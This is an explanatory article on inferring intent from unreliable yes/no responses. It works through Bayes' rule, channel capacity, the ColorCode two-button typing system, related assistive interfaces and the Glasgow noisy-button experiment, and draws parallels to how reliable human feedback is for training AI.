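# Inferring what a person wants from unreliable yes/no answers: from two-button typing to human feedback for AI systems

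## Yes/no answers as uncertain evidence

Some people can communicate only through two signals. In the late stages of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, a person may be able to do little more than twitch a particular muscle or look left or right. Software can turn two signals into letters, choices and commands, but the signals are unreliable because muscles twitch involuntarily, sensors misread and attention slips. One remedy is to treat each press as evidence instead of as a command. The software keeps a probability for everything the person might mean and updates these probabilities after each press. *ColorCode* (Daly, 2022) describes a two-button typing system that works this way. Developers of AI systems face a similar problem when they ask people to approve or reject an AI's outputs and train the system towards whatever those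 answers seem to favour.

Four terms apply to both settings. The target is what the person wants and the software tries to infer. It may be a letter, an action, a goal or a standard of good output. A binary response is an answer with two possible values, such as yes/no or approve/reject. The decoder is the procedure that turns a series of responses into probabilities over possible targets. The error rate, f, is the probability that a response is the opposite of the correct one for the target.

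### Multiplying the odds

Suppose a carer asks a person who cannot speak whether they want the window open. The person knows what they want and answers by pressing yes or no, but hits the wrong button one time in ten. It is a cold night, so before the person answers, the carer thinks they are four times as likely to want the window shut as open. This initial belief is called the prior, and expressed as odds of "open" to "shut", it is 1:4.

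To learn anything from a press, the carer also needs an error model, which is an assumption about how probable each answer is under each target. (Statisticians call it the likelihood.) With f = 0.1, a person who wants the window open presses yes 90% of the time, and a person who wants it shut presses yes 10% of the time. A yes is therefore nine times more probable under "open" than under "shut". That 9 is the likelihood ratio, and it is all that Bayes' rule needs from the answer when the rule is in its odds form:

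posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The posterior is the carer's set of probabilities after an answer. One yes moves the odds from 1:4 to 9:4, which makes "open" about 69% probable. These odds are the prior for the next answer. A second yes raises them to 81:4, or about 95%. If the second answer is no instead, it divides the odds by 9 and returns them to 1:4.

MacKay (2003), in *Introduction to Information Theory*, writes the general factor as (1 − f)/f. Each yes multiplies the odds by this factor and each no divides them by it, so only the difference between the number of yeses and noes matters. Twelve yeses and ten noes shift the odds as much as two yeses. MacKay shows that the best decoder follows the majority when the two targets start out equally probable, but this may not hold with an uneven prior. If the odds start at 1:20, a single yes raises them only to 9:20, so the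 carer should leave the window alone and ask again.

Longer lists of targets work the same way, because only the relative sizes of the likelihoods affect the result. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* illustrates this with a murder mystery. Say the person might want the window open, a blanket, some water or the light off, at odds of 4:2:1:1, and the carer asks, "Is it the window or the water?" A yes multiplies the odds of both by 9 relative to the other two, giving 36:2:9:1. The probability of the window rises from 50% to 75%, and water is now more likely than the blanket. Typing software does this with letters, and much of its design consists of choosing which letters to group together in each question.

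The accuracy of the result depends on the error model. If the person errs one time in four, one yes should multiply the odds by 3, and two should multiply them by 9. A carer who still assumes f = 0.1 multiplies them by 81 after two. An error model is misspecified when it does not match how the person really answers, and here the misspecification makes the carer confident sooner than the answers justify.

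### What one answer is worth

Bayes' rule shows what to do with an answer. Working out how many answers a decoder needs takes a unit of information, and Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, supplied one: the bit, a word Shannon credits to J. W. Tukey. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally probable options. Entropy measures uncertainty in the same unit. To find it, take each option's probability p, multiply by log₂(1/p), and add up the results. Four equally probable options have an entropy of 2 bits. The 26 letters and a space would have 4.75 bits if all were equally probable, and they have less in real text, where some characters are much likelier than others. For a single event that happens with probability f, such as a slip of the thumb, the entropy is

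h(f) = f log₂(1/f) + (1 − f) log₂(1/(1 − f))

Engineers have a standard model for a line that flips each binary symbol with the same probability f, independently of the rest: the binary symmetric channel. MacKay's example is a disk drive that misrecords one bit in ten. Williamson, Quek and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient human-machine control with asymmetric marginal reliability input devices*, apply the model to human input, as a "noisy button". Its channel capacity, the most information that responses with a given error rate can convey reliably, is

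C = 1 − h(f) bits per response

Shannon explains why subtracting the error rate f itself gives the wrong capacity. If a line carries 1,000 binary digits a second and 1% arrive flipped, the loss is 81 bits a second rather than 10, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. If half arrive flipped, about 500 a second are still correct, but the receiver could do equally well by tossing a coin, so the capacity is zero.

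At f = 0.1, the two terms of h(f) are 0.332 and 0.137, so the capacity is 1 − (0.332 + 0.137) ≈ 0.53 bits per answer. The table gives the capacity for other values of f, along with the factor by which one yes multiplies the odds.

| Error rate f | Factor for one yes | Capacity (bits per answer) | Answers per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.92 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.19 | 5.3 |
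| 0.35 | 1.9 | 0.07 | about 15 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | no number is enough |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is the reciprocal of capacity, which Williamson and colleagues prefer because it measures how many decisions a user has to make. They focus on devices that err between 5% and 35% of the time, including brain-computer interfaces that detect imagined movements through electrodes on the scalp. The number of decisions rises steeply across that range. Even with an ideal scheme, choosing one of 27 equally probable characters takes about 25 presses at f = 0.25 and about 72 at f = 0.35.

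The two buttons may also differ in reliability, in which case a yes and a no don't cancel out. Suppose someone presses yes 30% of the time when the correct answer is no, but presses no only 5% of the time when the correct answer is yes. A yes then multiplies the odds that the correct answer is yes by about 3, while a no divides them by 14.

As the bottom row of the table shows, a person who always presses the opposite button is as informative as one who never errs, once the decoder knows about the swap. Shannon distinguishes noise from "distortion", in which a given message always comes out the same way. The receiver can undo distortion by applying the inverse, provided that no two different messages come out alike.

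Capacity is an upper limit, and simple repetition falls far short of it. At f = 0.1, sending each digit three times and taking the majority cuts the error from 10% to about 3%. MacKay calculates that reducing it to one in a million billion takes about 60 repetitions of every digit, whereas the best codes need only about two transmitted digits per message digit if the message is long enough. People can't run such codes in their heads, because the efficient ones work on blocks of thousands of digits. Williamson and colleagues address this by showing the person on a screen how the decoder has interpreted the presses so far. With this feedback, short exchanges can come close to capacity, though the feedback does not increase capacity itself.

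### Slips and consistent mistakes

All of these figures assume that errors are random. The JCGM, the international committee responsible for the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the component of measurement error that varies unpredictably when someone repeats a measurement, and systematic error as the component that stays constant or varies predictably. For yes/no answers, a random error is a slip that occurs independently on each response. A systematic error depends on what the person is judging, so it recurs in the same direction each time, often across many people.

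Pressing the wrong button by accident is a random error. If the carer asks about the window again, the person will probably press the right one. Other errors are systematic. Most people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017), but the capital is Harrisburg. The same people do well when asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. They get the Philadelphia question wrong because they expect such a large, famous city to be the capital, not because they pressed the wrong button or weren't paying attention.

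Asking again helps when the error is a slip of the thumb, but not when the person mistakenly believes that Philadelphia is the capital. Each further yes multiplies the odds by 9 only if errors are independent from one press to the next. Someone who believes that Philadelphia is the capital will repeat the yes whatever the truth is. Given the first yes, the second is equally probable under both possibilities, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds should not change. A decoder that multiplies by 9 anyway will report rising confidence without having received any new information. Asking more people corrects for one person's mistaken belief, but not for a mistaken belief they share.

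A known systematic error can sometimes be corrected, as the JCGM notes, and swapped buttons are the easy case. The Philadelphia question does not meet Shannon's condition that different messages must produce different signals. People with the mistaken belief answer yes when the true answer is no, and they would also answer yes if the true answer were yes, so the truth cannot be recovered by reversing their answers. A target is identifiable if enough responses could single it out, given the assumptions made about how people answer. The truth about Philadelphia is not identifiable from these people's answers alone.

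People who judge AI outputs make errors that look like slips. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days to compare the same pairs of chatbot answers again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. If each judgement is independently wrong with probability f, two judgements agree with probability (1 − f)² + f², which equals 0.68 when f = 0.2. On this reading, one judgement carries about 0.28 bits. The estimate is rough, partly because the scale also let people call two answers about the same. A single f also doesn't fit all the judgements. Agreement was 74% where the person had first called one answer much better (f ≈ 0.15) and 59% where they had called it slightly better (f ≈ 0.29).

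A retest of this kind cannot detect systematic error, because a person who makes the same mistake twice gives the same answer twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative". (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an AI on people's verdicts.) Such a rater can be very consistent while measuring something other than what the developer intended. Ghafouri and colleagues think disagreement between raters is mostly random error when the raters understand the criterion alike, already hold stable views, and use an interface that does not push them one way. These conditions plausibly hold when one answer is clearly better than the other, but often fail for judgements about values. In two datasets of human feedback they found inconsistency that leaned in particular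 directions, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Some of those majorities may have been so thin that any removal of raters would have reversed them, but the figure is too large to ignore.

Williamson and colleagues restrict the noisy-button model to transient errors and expressly exclude lasting problems of thinking or perception, such as an inability to identify the target. That restriction is reasonable for typing, since people generally know which letter they want. It is less obviously reasonable for a person reviewing an AI's essay or computer code. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) models human feedback as a two-stage channel from what the person truly wants, through a mind of limited capacity, to the feedback. A reviewer can press the button they meant to press and still approve the wrong thing, because the error happened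 before the press. This leaves open when an AI system can treat a person's approvals as presses of a noisy button.

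## ColorCode: typing with two buttons

Wrong presses in typing are usually slips, so a noisy-button decoder suits the task, but most two-button typing software does not use one. Instead, the first button moves a highlight along the keys and the second selects the highlighted key, so the tenth key can take nine presses to reach and one to select. ColorCode, which Daly presented in May 2022 at a workshop on language technology for assistive devices, continually updates probabilities instead of moving a highlight.

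The screen shows a keyboard on which every key is either red or blue. One button means red and the other means blue. The person finds the key they want and clicks the button that matches its colour. The software then updates the probability of every key and recolours the keyboard, and the person clicks again. When one key reaches a probability of 0.95, the software types that character, plays a sound and starts on the next one. The keys never move, so the person can keep their eyes on the one they want.

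### One letter, click by click

For each key k, the software holds a probability P(k) that k is the target. A click of colour c changes it by Bayes' rule:

P(k | c) = P(c | k) P(k) / Σ P(c | k′) P(k′)

The sum runs over all the keys and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. P(c | k) is the error model. It equals the probability that a click is correct if key k has the colour of the click, and the error rate if it has the other colour.

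In a simple example, a keyboard has four keys, A, B, C and D, with prior probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Clicks are 90% reliable, and the person wants A. The software colours A and D red and B and C blue, and the person clicks red. The software then multiplies the probabilities of the red keys by 0.9 and those of the blue keys by 0.1, which gives 0.36 for A, 0.03 for B, 0.02 for C and 0.09 for D. These add up to 0.5, so dividing each by 0.5 gives the second row of the table. Next, the software colours A red and the other keys blue. If the person clicks red, A passes the threshold, but if they click blue by mistake, D becomes the most likely key.

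| Clicks so far | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Red, with A and D red | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Then red, with only A red (correct) | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Or blue, with only A red (a slip) | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| After the slip, blue, with only D red | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The last row shows how the person corrects the slip. After the slip, D has half the probability, so the software gives it one colour and the other three keys the other, and the person correctly clicks blue. Every key has now matched two of the three clicks, so the probabilities return to their starting values. Two more correct clicks select A. Because of the slip, typing A takes five clicks instead of two, but the software still types the right letter.

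### Splitting the keyboard

If every key were red, a click would give the software no information. At a given error rate, a click is most informative when the two colours are equally probable beforehand. The information it carries is the entropy of the colour the software will observe, minus the entropy of the error, h(f). In the example, the first split is exactly even, so the click carries 0.53 bits, the full capacity of a button with a 10% error rate. The second split is 0.72 to 0.28, so the click carries only 0.44 bits.

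Finding the most even split is hard in general, since even 28 keys can be divided into two groups in more than 130 million ways. ColorCode uses a greedy shortcut that goes through the keys from most to least probable and gives each one to whichever colour has the smaller total probability so far. A goes to red and B to blue. C also goes to blue, which has only 0.3 at that point, and D goes to red.

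Daly also tried Huffman coding, a compression method that gives more likely letters shorter sequences of clicks. It did slightly better than the even split when the simulated user made no errors, but worse when the user made errors.

The even split is the best choice only if both buttons err equally often, as Higger, Quivira and colleagues (2016) explain in *Recursive Bayesian Coding for BCIs*. Their brain-computer interface (BCI), Shuffle Speller, is ColorCode's closest forerunner. It groups letters around six flickering lights. The user looks at the light nearest the letter they want, and electrodes on the scalp detect which flicker the brain is following. Using a table of how often it confuses each light with each of the others, the software arranges the letters so that the next response should reduce uncertainty the most. After each response, the letters move to new lights. In a footnote,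 Higger and colleagues suggest leaving the letters in place and changing their colours, which ColorCode later did.

ColorCode uses one error rate for both buttons. Suppose a person's red clicks are wrong far more often than their blue ones, like the person in the previous section whose yes multiplied the odds by about 3 and whose no divided them by 14. If the person used both buttons equally often, ColorCode would settle on an error rate of about 17% and multiply the odds by a little under 5 for either colour, giving red clicks too much weight and blue clicks too little. How much this matters depends on the person. In Shuffle Speller's test with ten people, most made fairly symmetric errors, and the more elaborate arrangement differed only slightly from an even split. The elaborate arrangement was considerably faster for a simulated user whose accuracy ranged from 90% on one light to 40%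 on another.

Errors can also depend on which key a person wants. Higger, Quivira and Erdogmus (2019) point out in *User-Adaptive Text Entry for Augmentative and Alternative Communication* that people may be more likely to hit a key next to the one they want. In ColorCode, the equivalent would be reading the colour of a neighbouring key. A single error rate cannot represent these errors, because they would occur only when the two keys differ in colour, and each would favour the neighbour.

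### The language model as prior

At the start of each character, the prior comes from a 12-gram character model, which estimates the next character from the previous eleven. The model was trained on billions of words of text resembling what users of such devices write. After "q", for example, "u" starts with most of the probability and may need only one click.

Using a language model to reduce typing effort predates ColorCode. *Hands-free Text Entry using Inverse Arithmetic Coding* (Ward and MacKay, 2002) describes Dasher, in which the user steers through an expanding display of possible continuations, with more likely letters easier to reach. Arithmetic coding compresses text by giving predictable text short codes. Dasher reverses this, expanding a few gestures into text. Later versions also accept button presses. According to the Ace Centre's Dasher manual, a user with two buttons moves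 through a menu with one and selects from it with the other.

A good prior saves clicks on predictable text, such as a stock phrase, and adds them on surprising text, such as an unusual name. With 90% reliable clicks, each click multiplies a key's odds by at most 9, so a letter that starts at probability 0.4 needs at least two clicks to reach 0.95, while one that starts at 0.001 needs at least five. The person can always select the less likely letter with enough clicks.

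Character models have improved since ColorCode. *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (Gaines and Vertanen, 2025) compared a 12-gram model of the same kind as ColorCode's with a neural language model of about 350 million parameters adapted to conversational text. On five test sets of stored text, with nobody typing, the average uncertainty per character fell from about 1.34 bits to 1.08. If ColorCode's clicks fell in proportion, a user would need about a fifth fewer. The neural model takes 78 milliseconds per prediction instead of 0.1, which hardly matters to someone who clicks every second or two.

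The same comparison included a test set of talks that a Dasher user with ALS had written. The neural model still beat the 12-gram model on these talks, but adapting it to everyday conversation made its predictions slightly worse. The user was writing long, carefully prepared sentences about their life rather than small talk. Gaines and Vertanen think adapting the model to the individual's own writing would bring much larger gains, though how to do so privately remains unsolved.

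### The undo key

With a threshold of 0.95, up to one selection in twenty will be wrong even if all the probabilities are accurate. ColorCode therefore has an undo key, which has a colour and a probability like any other key. Shuffle Speller gave its backspace a constant 5%. Daly instead sets the starting probability of undo to the chance that the previous selection was wrong:

P(undo) = 1 − P(previous key, when selected)

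After A wins with probability 0.96, undo starts the next round at 0.04 and the letters share the other 0.96. From 0.04, undo needs at least three clicks to win. If A had won with probability 0.999, undo would start at 0.001, leaving almost all the probability for the letters.

When the person selects undo, the software deletes the character and restores the probabilities it held when it chose that character, so the earlier clicks still count. It then lowers the deleted character's probability to the chance that undo was a mistake, and scales up the rest so that the total is 1. Suppose the person in the example wanted B, but two slips produced A, and undo then wins with a probability of 0.96. A drops to 0.04, D rises to 0.62 and B to 0.21. D is ahead of B because the clicks that led to A include one slip if the target was D and two if it was B.

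The undo probability is only as accurate as the error model used to calculate it. If a person makes mistakes more often than the software estimates, selections are less certain than they appear, and undo starts with too low a probability for the people who need it most.

### Learning the error rate from its own selections

The example assumed 90% reliability, but nobody knows a new user's error rate in advance, so ColorCode learns it during typing. It describes its uncertainty about the reliability with a Beta distribution, a standard curve over the possible values of a probability. The curve's shape depends on two counts, α for correct clicks, which starts at 9, and β for wrong clicks, which starts at 1. The estimated reliability is α/(α + β), so the likelihood ratio of a click is α/β. The starting values amount to ten imaginary clicks, and real clicks soon outweigh them.

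After each selection, the software adds one to α for every click leading to it that matched the selected key's colour at the time, and one to β for every click that didn't. The five-click route to A would bring α to 13 and β to 2. The next click would then multiply odds by 6.5 instead of 9, and the software would need more evidence before typing.

ColorCode's weak point is that it has no record of what the person meant to type, so it assumes the selected key was the intended one. If the selection was wrong and the person undoes it, ColorCode removes the counts it added for that selection. If the person doesn't notice the error, or leaves it because correcting it is tiring, the false counts remain.

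They also tend to be false in one direction. As long as the estimated error rate is above 5%, no single click can raise a key's probability from one half or less to the 0.95 it needs to win. The winning key must therefore have a probability above one half before the last click, and the greedy rule then gives it a colour to itself. If it is the wrong key, the intended key had the other colour, so the last click was a slip, but the software counts it as correct.

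Ordinary random slips distort the software's estimate of the error rate only slightly. With two equally probable keys and a true error rate of 10%, software that selects a key once it is two clicks ahead needs 2.44 clicks on average. It records 0.22 of those as wrong, so its estimate settles near 9%. Undoing wrong selections does not correct the estimate, because undo deletes their counts without replacing them with the true ones, and the remaining correct selections have the same average mix of clicks for and against the winning key. At a true error rate of 25%, the same two-click lead would yield a recorded rate of about 19%.

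Consistent errors are far more serious. Suppose a carer has plugged in the two buttons the wrong way round, so every click is reversed, and the person wants A. On the four-key keyboard, the first click registers as blue and puts B ahead with probability 0.54. The software then colours B against the rest, and the next two clicks both register as B's colour, so it selects B with probability 0.99. All three clicks matched the selected key, so α rises to 12 and the estimated error rate falls from 10% to 8%, although the true rate is 100%. The person cannot easily undo the selection, because the clicks needed to reach undo are reversed too. ColorCode cannot detect the swap from its own selections.

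A few clicks with a known target would expose the problem immediately. Shuffle Speller begins with a calibration session of this kind, in which the user looks at each of the six lights 20 times for five seconds each, which takes ten minutes in all. Daly counts the lack of a calibration session as an advantage of ColorCode, and it may well be one for someone who tires quickly. A brief check that the person can select a few named letters would still be worth the time.

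Nomon, the system that inspired much of ColorCode, also learns from its own selections. Broderick and MacKay designed it for people who can operate only one button (*Fast and Flexible Selection with a Single Switch*, 2009). Each option on the screen has a small clock with a rotating hand, and the user clicks when the hand of the wanted option passes noon. The hands point in different directions, so the timing of a click is evidence about which clock the user is watching. Nomon learns how early or late each user tends to click, but it waits for two more selections before learning from any given one. If the user undoes the selection in that time, Nomon doesn't learn from it. Otherwise, like ColorCode, it assumes the selection was correct.

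That seems to have worked for a practised user. Broderick had to undo three of 1,714 selections, or about 0.2%, which agreed with the error probability Nomon had calculated. This result comes from one expert who noticed mistakes, so it doesn't show how well the method works for someone who misses them.

Nomon also gives recent clicks more weight, whereas ColorCode weights all clicks equally and treats the error rate as constant. Suppose a person makes 1,000 clicks with 5% errors, then gets tired and makes errors on 20% of the next 200. Even if ColorCode identified every error correctly, it would then estimate an error rate of only 7.5%.

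### Simulated typing, and no users yet

Daly tested ColorCode with a simulated user typing text that resembled the messages of people who use such devices. The simulated user needed 2.07 clicks per character, compared with a theoretical minimum of 1.73 for this language model on this text. The minimum is the cross-entropy, the average of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave to the character that came next. An error-free click can carry at most one bit, so no scheme that relies on the same model could average fewer clicks. Part of the gap is unavoidable in a system that colours keys for one character at a time, because the keys can't be divided into two equally likely groups once one letter's probability passes 50%.

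Daly then made the simulated user click the wrong colour at random with probability f, and measured the information rate, which is the number of clicks needed without errors divided by the number needed with them. This rate stayed close to the channel capacity over the range of error rates tested. At f = 0.1, the capacity is 0.53, so a character would take about 3.9 clicks at capacity. Because the rate is relative to ColorCode's own error-free performance, "nearly optimal" refers only to how ColorCode handles errors. Even without errors, it needs 2.07 clicks per character, compared with a minimum of 1.73. Starting from that minimum, a character at f = 0.1 would take about 3.3 clicks.

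This is a strong result for such a simple method, but the simulated user was an easy test. Its slips were independent, equally likely on both buttons and constant in rate, as the error model assumes. It also used undo to correct every wrong selection, so the simulation included no unnoticed errors, which would leave false counts in place.

The simulation does not measure speed either. If a person took two seconds to find the key's new colour and click, they would type about 2.9 words per minute at 2.07 clicks per character, and about 1.5 at 3.9 clicks, counting five characters as a word. *A Usability Study of Nomon* (Bonaker, Nel and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which one-button scanning systems averaged 1.27 words per minute without word prediction and 2.49 with it. Whether ColorCode is faster than scanning therefore depends heavily on how quickly people can follow the changing colours,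 which nobody has measured. Daly called a user study a vital next step. The Daly code page doesn't mention one, and neither a study nor a direct successor seems to have appeared by late 2026.

Tests of Nomon suggest why a trial with people who have motor impairments is needed. In the original test, 16 people without motor impairments wrote 35% faster with Nomon than with a scanning keyboard, at 5.8 words per minute against 4.3. When Bonaker and colleagues tried an updated version with seven people who had motor impairments, most were faster with Nomon at picking pictures, but the results for typing were mixed. Nomon generally took more clicks per selection, which can be tiring, but six of the seven still preferred it.

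Participants had some difficulties that no simulated user would have. Two with dyslexia raised concerns about the word predictions, and another participant had trouble seeing the small clocks. Some were confused because the number of clicks per selection kept changing, even after a tutorial meant to prepare them for this. ColorCode's users would face the same uncertainty, since the software keeps asking until its probabilities reach the threshold. The Nomon tutorial also told people which clock to aim for, so the software could learn their timing from clicks with a known target. ColorCode could use a tutorial in a similar way.

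## The Glasgow experiment: selecting a target when a quarter of presses are reversed

Nobody seems to have tested ColorCode with users, but Williamson and colleagues at the University of Glasgow did test a similar decoder. They designed it mainly for brain-computer interfaces that detect imagined movements. These interfaces typically produce about one left/right decision a second and get between 10% and 40% of them wrong. Participants pressed keys on an ordinary keyboard while a computer reversed some of the presses at random, including a quarter of them in one condition.

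### Why undo is not enough

Most software handles errors by letting people undo them. This works well when errors are rare, but choosing undo is also a selection, so it can go wrong too.

Suppose a menu offers three letters and an undo, and each option takes two presses to select. If each press is reversed with probability f, both presses are correct, and the person gets the option they intended, with probability p = (1 − f)². A correct selection brings them one step closer to the finished text, by adding the right letter or removing a wrong one, and a wrong selection takes them one step further away. On average, they advance by 2p − 1 steps per selection. At f = 0.1 they advance 0.62 steps, so each letter takes about 1.6 selections. At f = 0.25 they advance only 0.125 steps, so each letter takes eight selections, or 16 presses. When f exceeds about 29%, p is below one half and errors accumulate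 faster than the person can remove them.

Larger menus fail at lower error rates. A menu with 64 options, which takes six presses per selection, fails once about 11% of presses are reversed. Williamson and colleagues call this failure a correction cascade. In their simulations, even the four-option menu was practically useless when more than 25% of presses were reversed.

Plain undo is inefficient because the software discards the presses behind each selection. If the person gets one press right and one wrong, the software makes no use of the right one. A decoder that keeps every press as evidence doesn't have this problem.

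### Splitting a line at the median

The Glasgow decoder uses an algorithm from communications engineering. Horstein (1960), in *Sequential transmission of digital information with feedback*, studied how to send data over an unreliable line when the sender can see what the receiver has received. In the Glasgow version, the person pressing the buttons is the sender, and the screen shows them what the software has received.

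The targets lie in a fixed order along a line, and each takes up a length equal to its prior probability. The software puts a mark at the median, the point with half the probability on each side. The person presses left or right to indicate which side of the mark the target is on. The software then multiplies the probability on the side of the registered press by 2(1 − f) and the probability on the other side by 2f. This is Bayes' rule, and the factors of 2 keep the total at 1 because each side held exactly half. The software then moves the mark to the new median for the next press.

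If f is zero, this is ordinary bisection, and every press eliminates half the line. If f is above zero, a press only makes half the line less likely. Suppose a person wants the 50th name in an alphabetical list of 200 equally likely names, and f = 0.25. The 50th name is to the left of every mark in the table, but the software registers the second press the wrong way round.

| Press | Mark falls after name | Correct press | Registered press |
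|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Left | Left |
| 2 | 67 | Left | Right |
| 3 | 89 | Left | Left |
| 4 | 74 | Left | Left |
| 5 | 59 | Left | (next press) |

The reversed press moves the mark away from the target, from 67 to 89, and two correct presses bring it back to 59. The person can keep answering the same question without noticing the error or switching to a different task to fix it. After four presses, names 68 to 74 are still individually the most likely, because they match all four registered presses and the 50th name matches only three. But the first 67 names have a combined probability of 57%, so the next mark falls among them. Finding one name in 200 at this error rate takes about 40 presses even with an ideal scheme.

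Putting the targets on a line makes an even split easy to find, unlike on ColorCode's keyboard. But the person must then be able to follow the order of the targets, which is possible with an alphabetical list but not with a set of unrelated pictures.

The decoder stops when its entropy has fallen by the number of bits needed to single out one target, plus an optional safety margin. It then selects the target at the median. A larger margin means fewer wrong selections but more presses. Williamson and colleagues simulated someone choosing among about 1,000 words with an eyebrow switch that errs 20% of the time and takes half a second per press. Without a margin, 8% of the words were wrong, and a correct word took about 25 seconds, including the time spent undoing mistakes. With a margin of seven bits, only 0.3% were wrong, but each word took about 33 seconds. Undo is therefore still useful,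 because correcting the few errors the decoder leaves takes less time than preventing most of them with a large margin.

Engineers long suspected that Horstein's method reached channel capacity, and Shayevitz and Feder (2009) proved it in *Optimal Feedback Communication via Posterior Matching*. They explain that, loosely speaking, the sender always answers the most informative yes/no question the receiver could ask. But capacity is a limit for long messages, and the method performs poorly with only a handful of targets. Williamson and colleagues recommend using it with more than 16. It suits choosing a name or a point on a map better than steering a wheelchair, where there are few commands and each has to arrive on time.

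### Buttons with different error rates

Horstein's method also works when one button is less reliable than the other. Suppose 5% of left presses register as right, and 45% of right presses register as left. The right button is barely better than a coin toss, but a registered "right" is still strong evidence for the right side, because left presses rarely register as right. The likelihood ratio is 0.55/0.05 = 11, which raises the right side's probability from 50% to 92%. A registered "left" is weaker evidence, because many right presses also register as left. Its likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.45 ≈ 2.1, which raises the left side's probability from 50% to only 68%.

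If the person needs both buttons equally often, the average error rate is 25%. Two buttons that each err 25% of the time carry less information. At capacity, they need about 5.3 presses per bit, compared with about 4.1 for the pair with unequal error rates. This advantage comes from knowing which responses to distrust, so a decoder with a single error rate, like ColorCode's, would lose it.

Computer scientists study the same problem under the name noisy binary search. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) relates the number of questions needed to the capacity of this asymmetric channel. The most informative place for the mark is then slightly off the median, because questions whose answer is more often "left" give the software slightly more information. Using the median anyway adds few presses, about 1% with error rates of 5% and 45%.

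### Nineteen people and 4,096 targets

Williamson and colleagues recruited 20 healthy adults with no relevant impairment. One apparently misunderstood the instructions and selected no targets in the training session, so the analysis covered the other 19. Participants had to select a red square on a screen by pressing the left or right shift key. The square could be in any of 4,096 positions, so selecting it took 12 bits of information.

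The software ran two decoders, one for each axis of the screen, and each question was about the axis on which the target's position was less certain. In early prototypes, people struggled when the same button meant "left" at one moment and "up" at the next. The designers solved this by turning the grid 45 degrees, so the dividing line was always diagonal and the answer always left or right. After each press, the display zoomed towards the decoder's current estimate of the target's location. If a reversed press sent the display the wrong way, the person saw this and pressed towards the square again.

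Each person selected six targets in each of five conditions, in random order. The computer reversed presses at fixed rates, and the decoder assumed rates two percentage points higher to allow for people's own mistakes.

| Presses reversed (one key / other key) | Targets selected, out of 6 | Presses per correct bit | Theoretical minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.76 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 15% / 15% | 5.53 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
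| 25% / 25% | 5.37 | 10.9 | 5.5 |
| 5% / 25% | 5.05 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| 5% / 45% | 5.21 | 9.3 | 4.1 |

With a quarter of their presses reversed, people still selected 5.37 of the six targets on average, although undo alone practically stops working at that error rate. Their only training was a short session in which the computer reversed no presses. But selecting targets was laborious. People made 8.35 presses per bit, or about 100 per target, and 11% of the selections were wrong.

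The test software had no undo, so Williamson and colleagues estimated how many more presses people would have needed to correct wrong selections and included these in the figure of 10.9 presses per correct bit. The theoretical minimum of 5.5 is slightly above the 5.3 for a 25% error rate because it uses the error rates observed in the experiment, which include people's own slips. Two figures in the paper look like mistakes. One table gives 1.9 presses per correct bit for this condition, which is below the theoretical minimum. Another gives 403 seconds per target, although 100 presses at the reported 0.42 seconds each would take 42 seconds.

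People made very few errors of their own, about 0.95% of presses on average. Each press took 0.42 seconds, of which 0.3 was a compulsory pause while the display moved. Deciding which side of a line a red square is on takes almost no thought, and nearly all the unreliability came from the computer, which reversed correct presses after people had made them.

Participants did worse in the unequal conditions than the simulations predicted. With error rates of 5% on one key and 25% on the other, 16% of selections were wrong, compared with the predicted 6%. Williamson and colleagues suspect that frustrated people pressed the less reliable key repeatedly without waiting to see the result. Such errors come in runs and mostly in one direction, unlike the computer's random reversals. The paper's abstract reports performance of 50–70% of the theoretical optimum, but in the two unequal conditions it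 was 39% and 44%.

The experiment was also easier than real use. Its only target was a bright red square, so nobody had to search for a label among thousands, and the decoder had nearly the right error rates from the start. Someone using a brain-computer interface would have neither advantage, and fatigue could change their error rate during a session.

### When the assumptions are wrong

Before the experiment, Williamson and colleagues ran thousands of simulated selections to see what happens when the decoder's assumptions fail.

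The assumed error rate was the sensitive setting. If the decoder assumed a rate even slightly too low, wrong selections multiplied and useful communication soon fell almost to zero. If it assumed a rate that was too high, selection only became slower. A choice between two equally likely targets shows why. Suppose the decoder assumes 10% errors when the true rate is 25%, as the carer did. It may treat a lead of two presses as odds of 81:1 when the true odds are only 9:1, so its calculated chance of error is about 1% but the true chance is 10%. Undoing these mistakes takes more selections, which are also less reliable than the decoder assumes. If the true rate is instead 10% and the decoder assumes 25%, it needs a lead of four presses to reach 81:1. This takes about twice as long, but the decoder almost never selects the wrong target.

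This is why the Glasgow decoder adds a margin to the error rate, but the margin has to be large enough. In one simulation, the decoder for a four-command wheelchair was set for error rates of 6% and 35%. When the true rates were 10% and 40%, wrong commands, which move the rider in ways that cannot be undone, rose from 1% to 8%.

The decoder can also update its estimate of the error rate during use. It compares the number of presses each selection took with the number expected at the current estimate, and raises the estimate if the selection took more. Unlike ColorCode, it doesn't need to identify which presses were wrong. In simulations the estimate took around 100 selections to settle, which is fast enough for slow drift but too slow for a sensor that suddenly comes loose.

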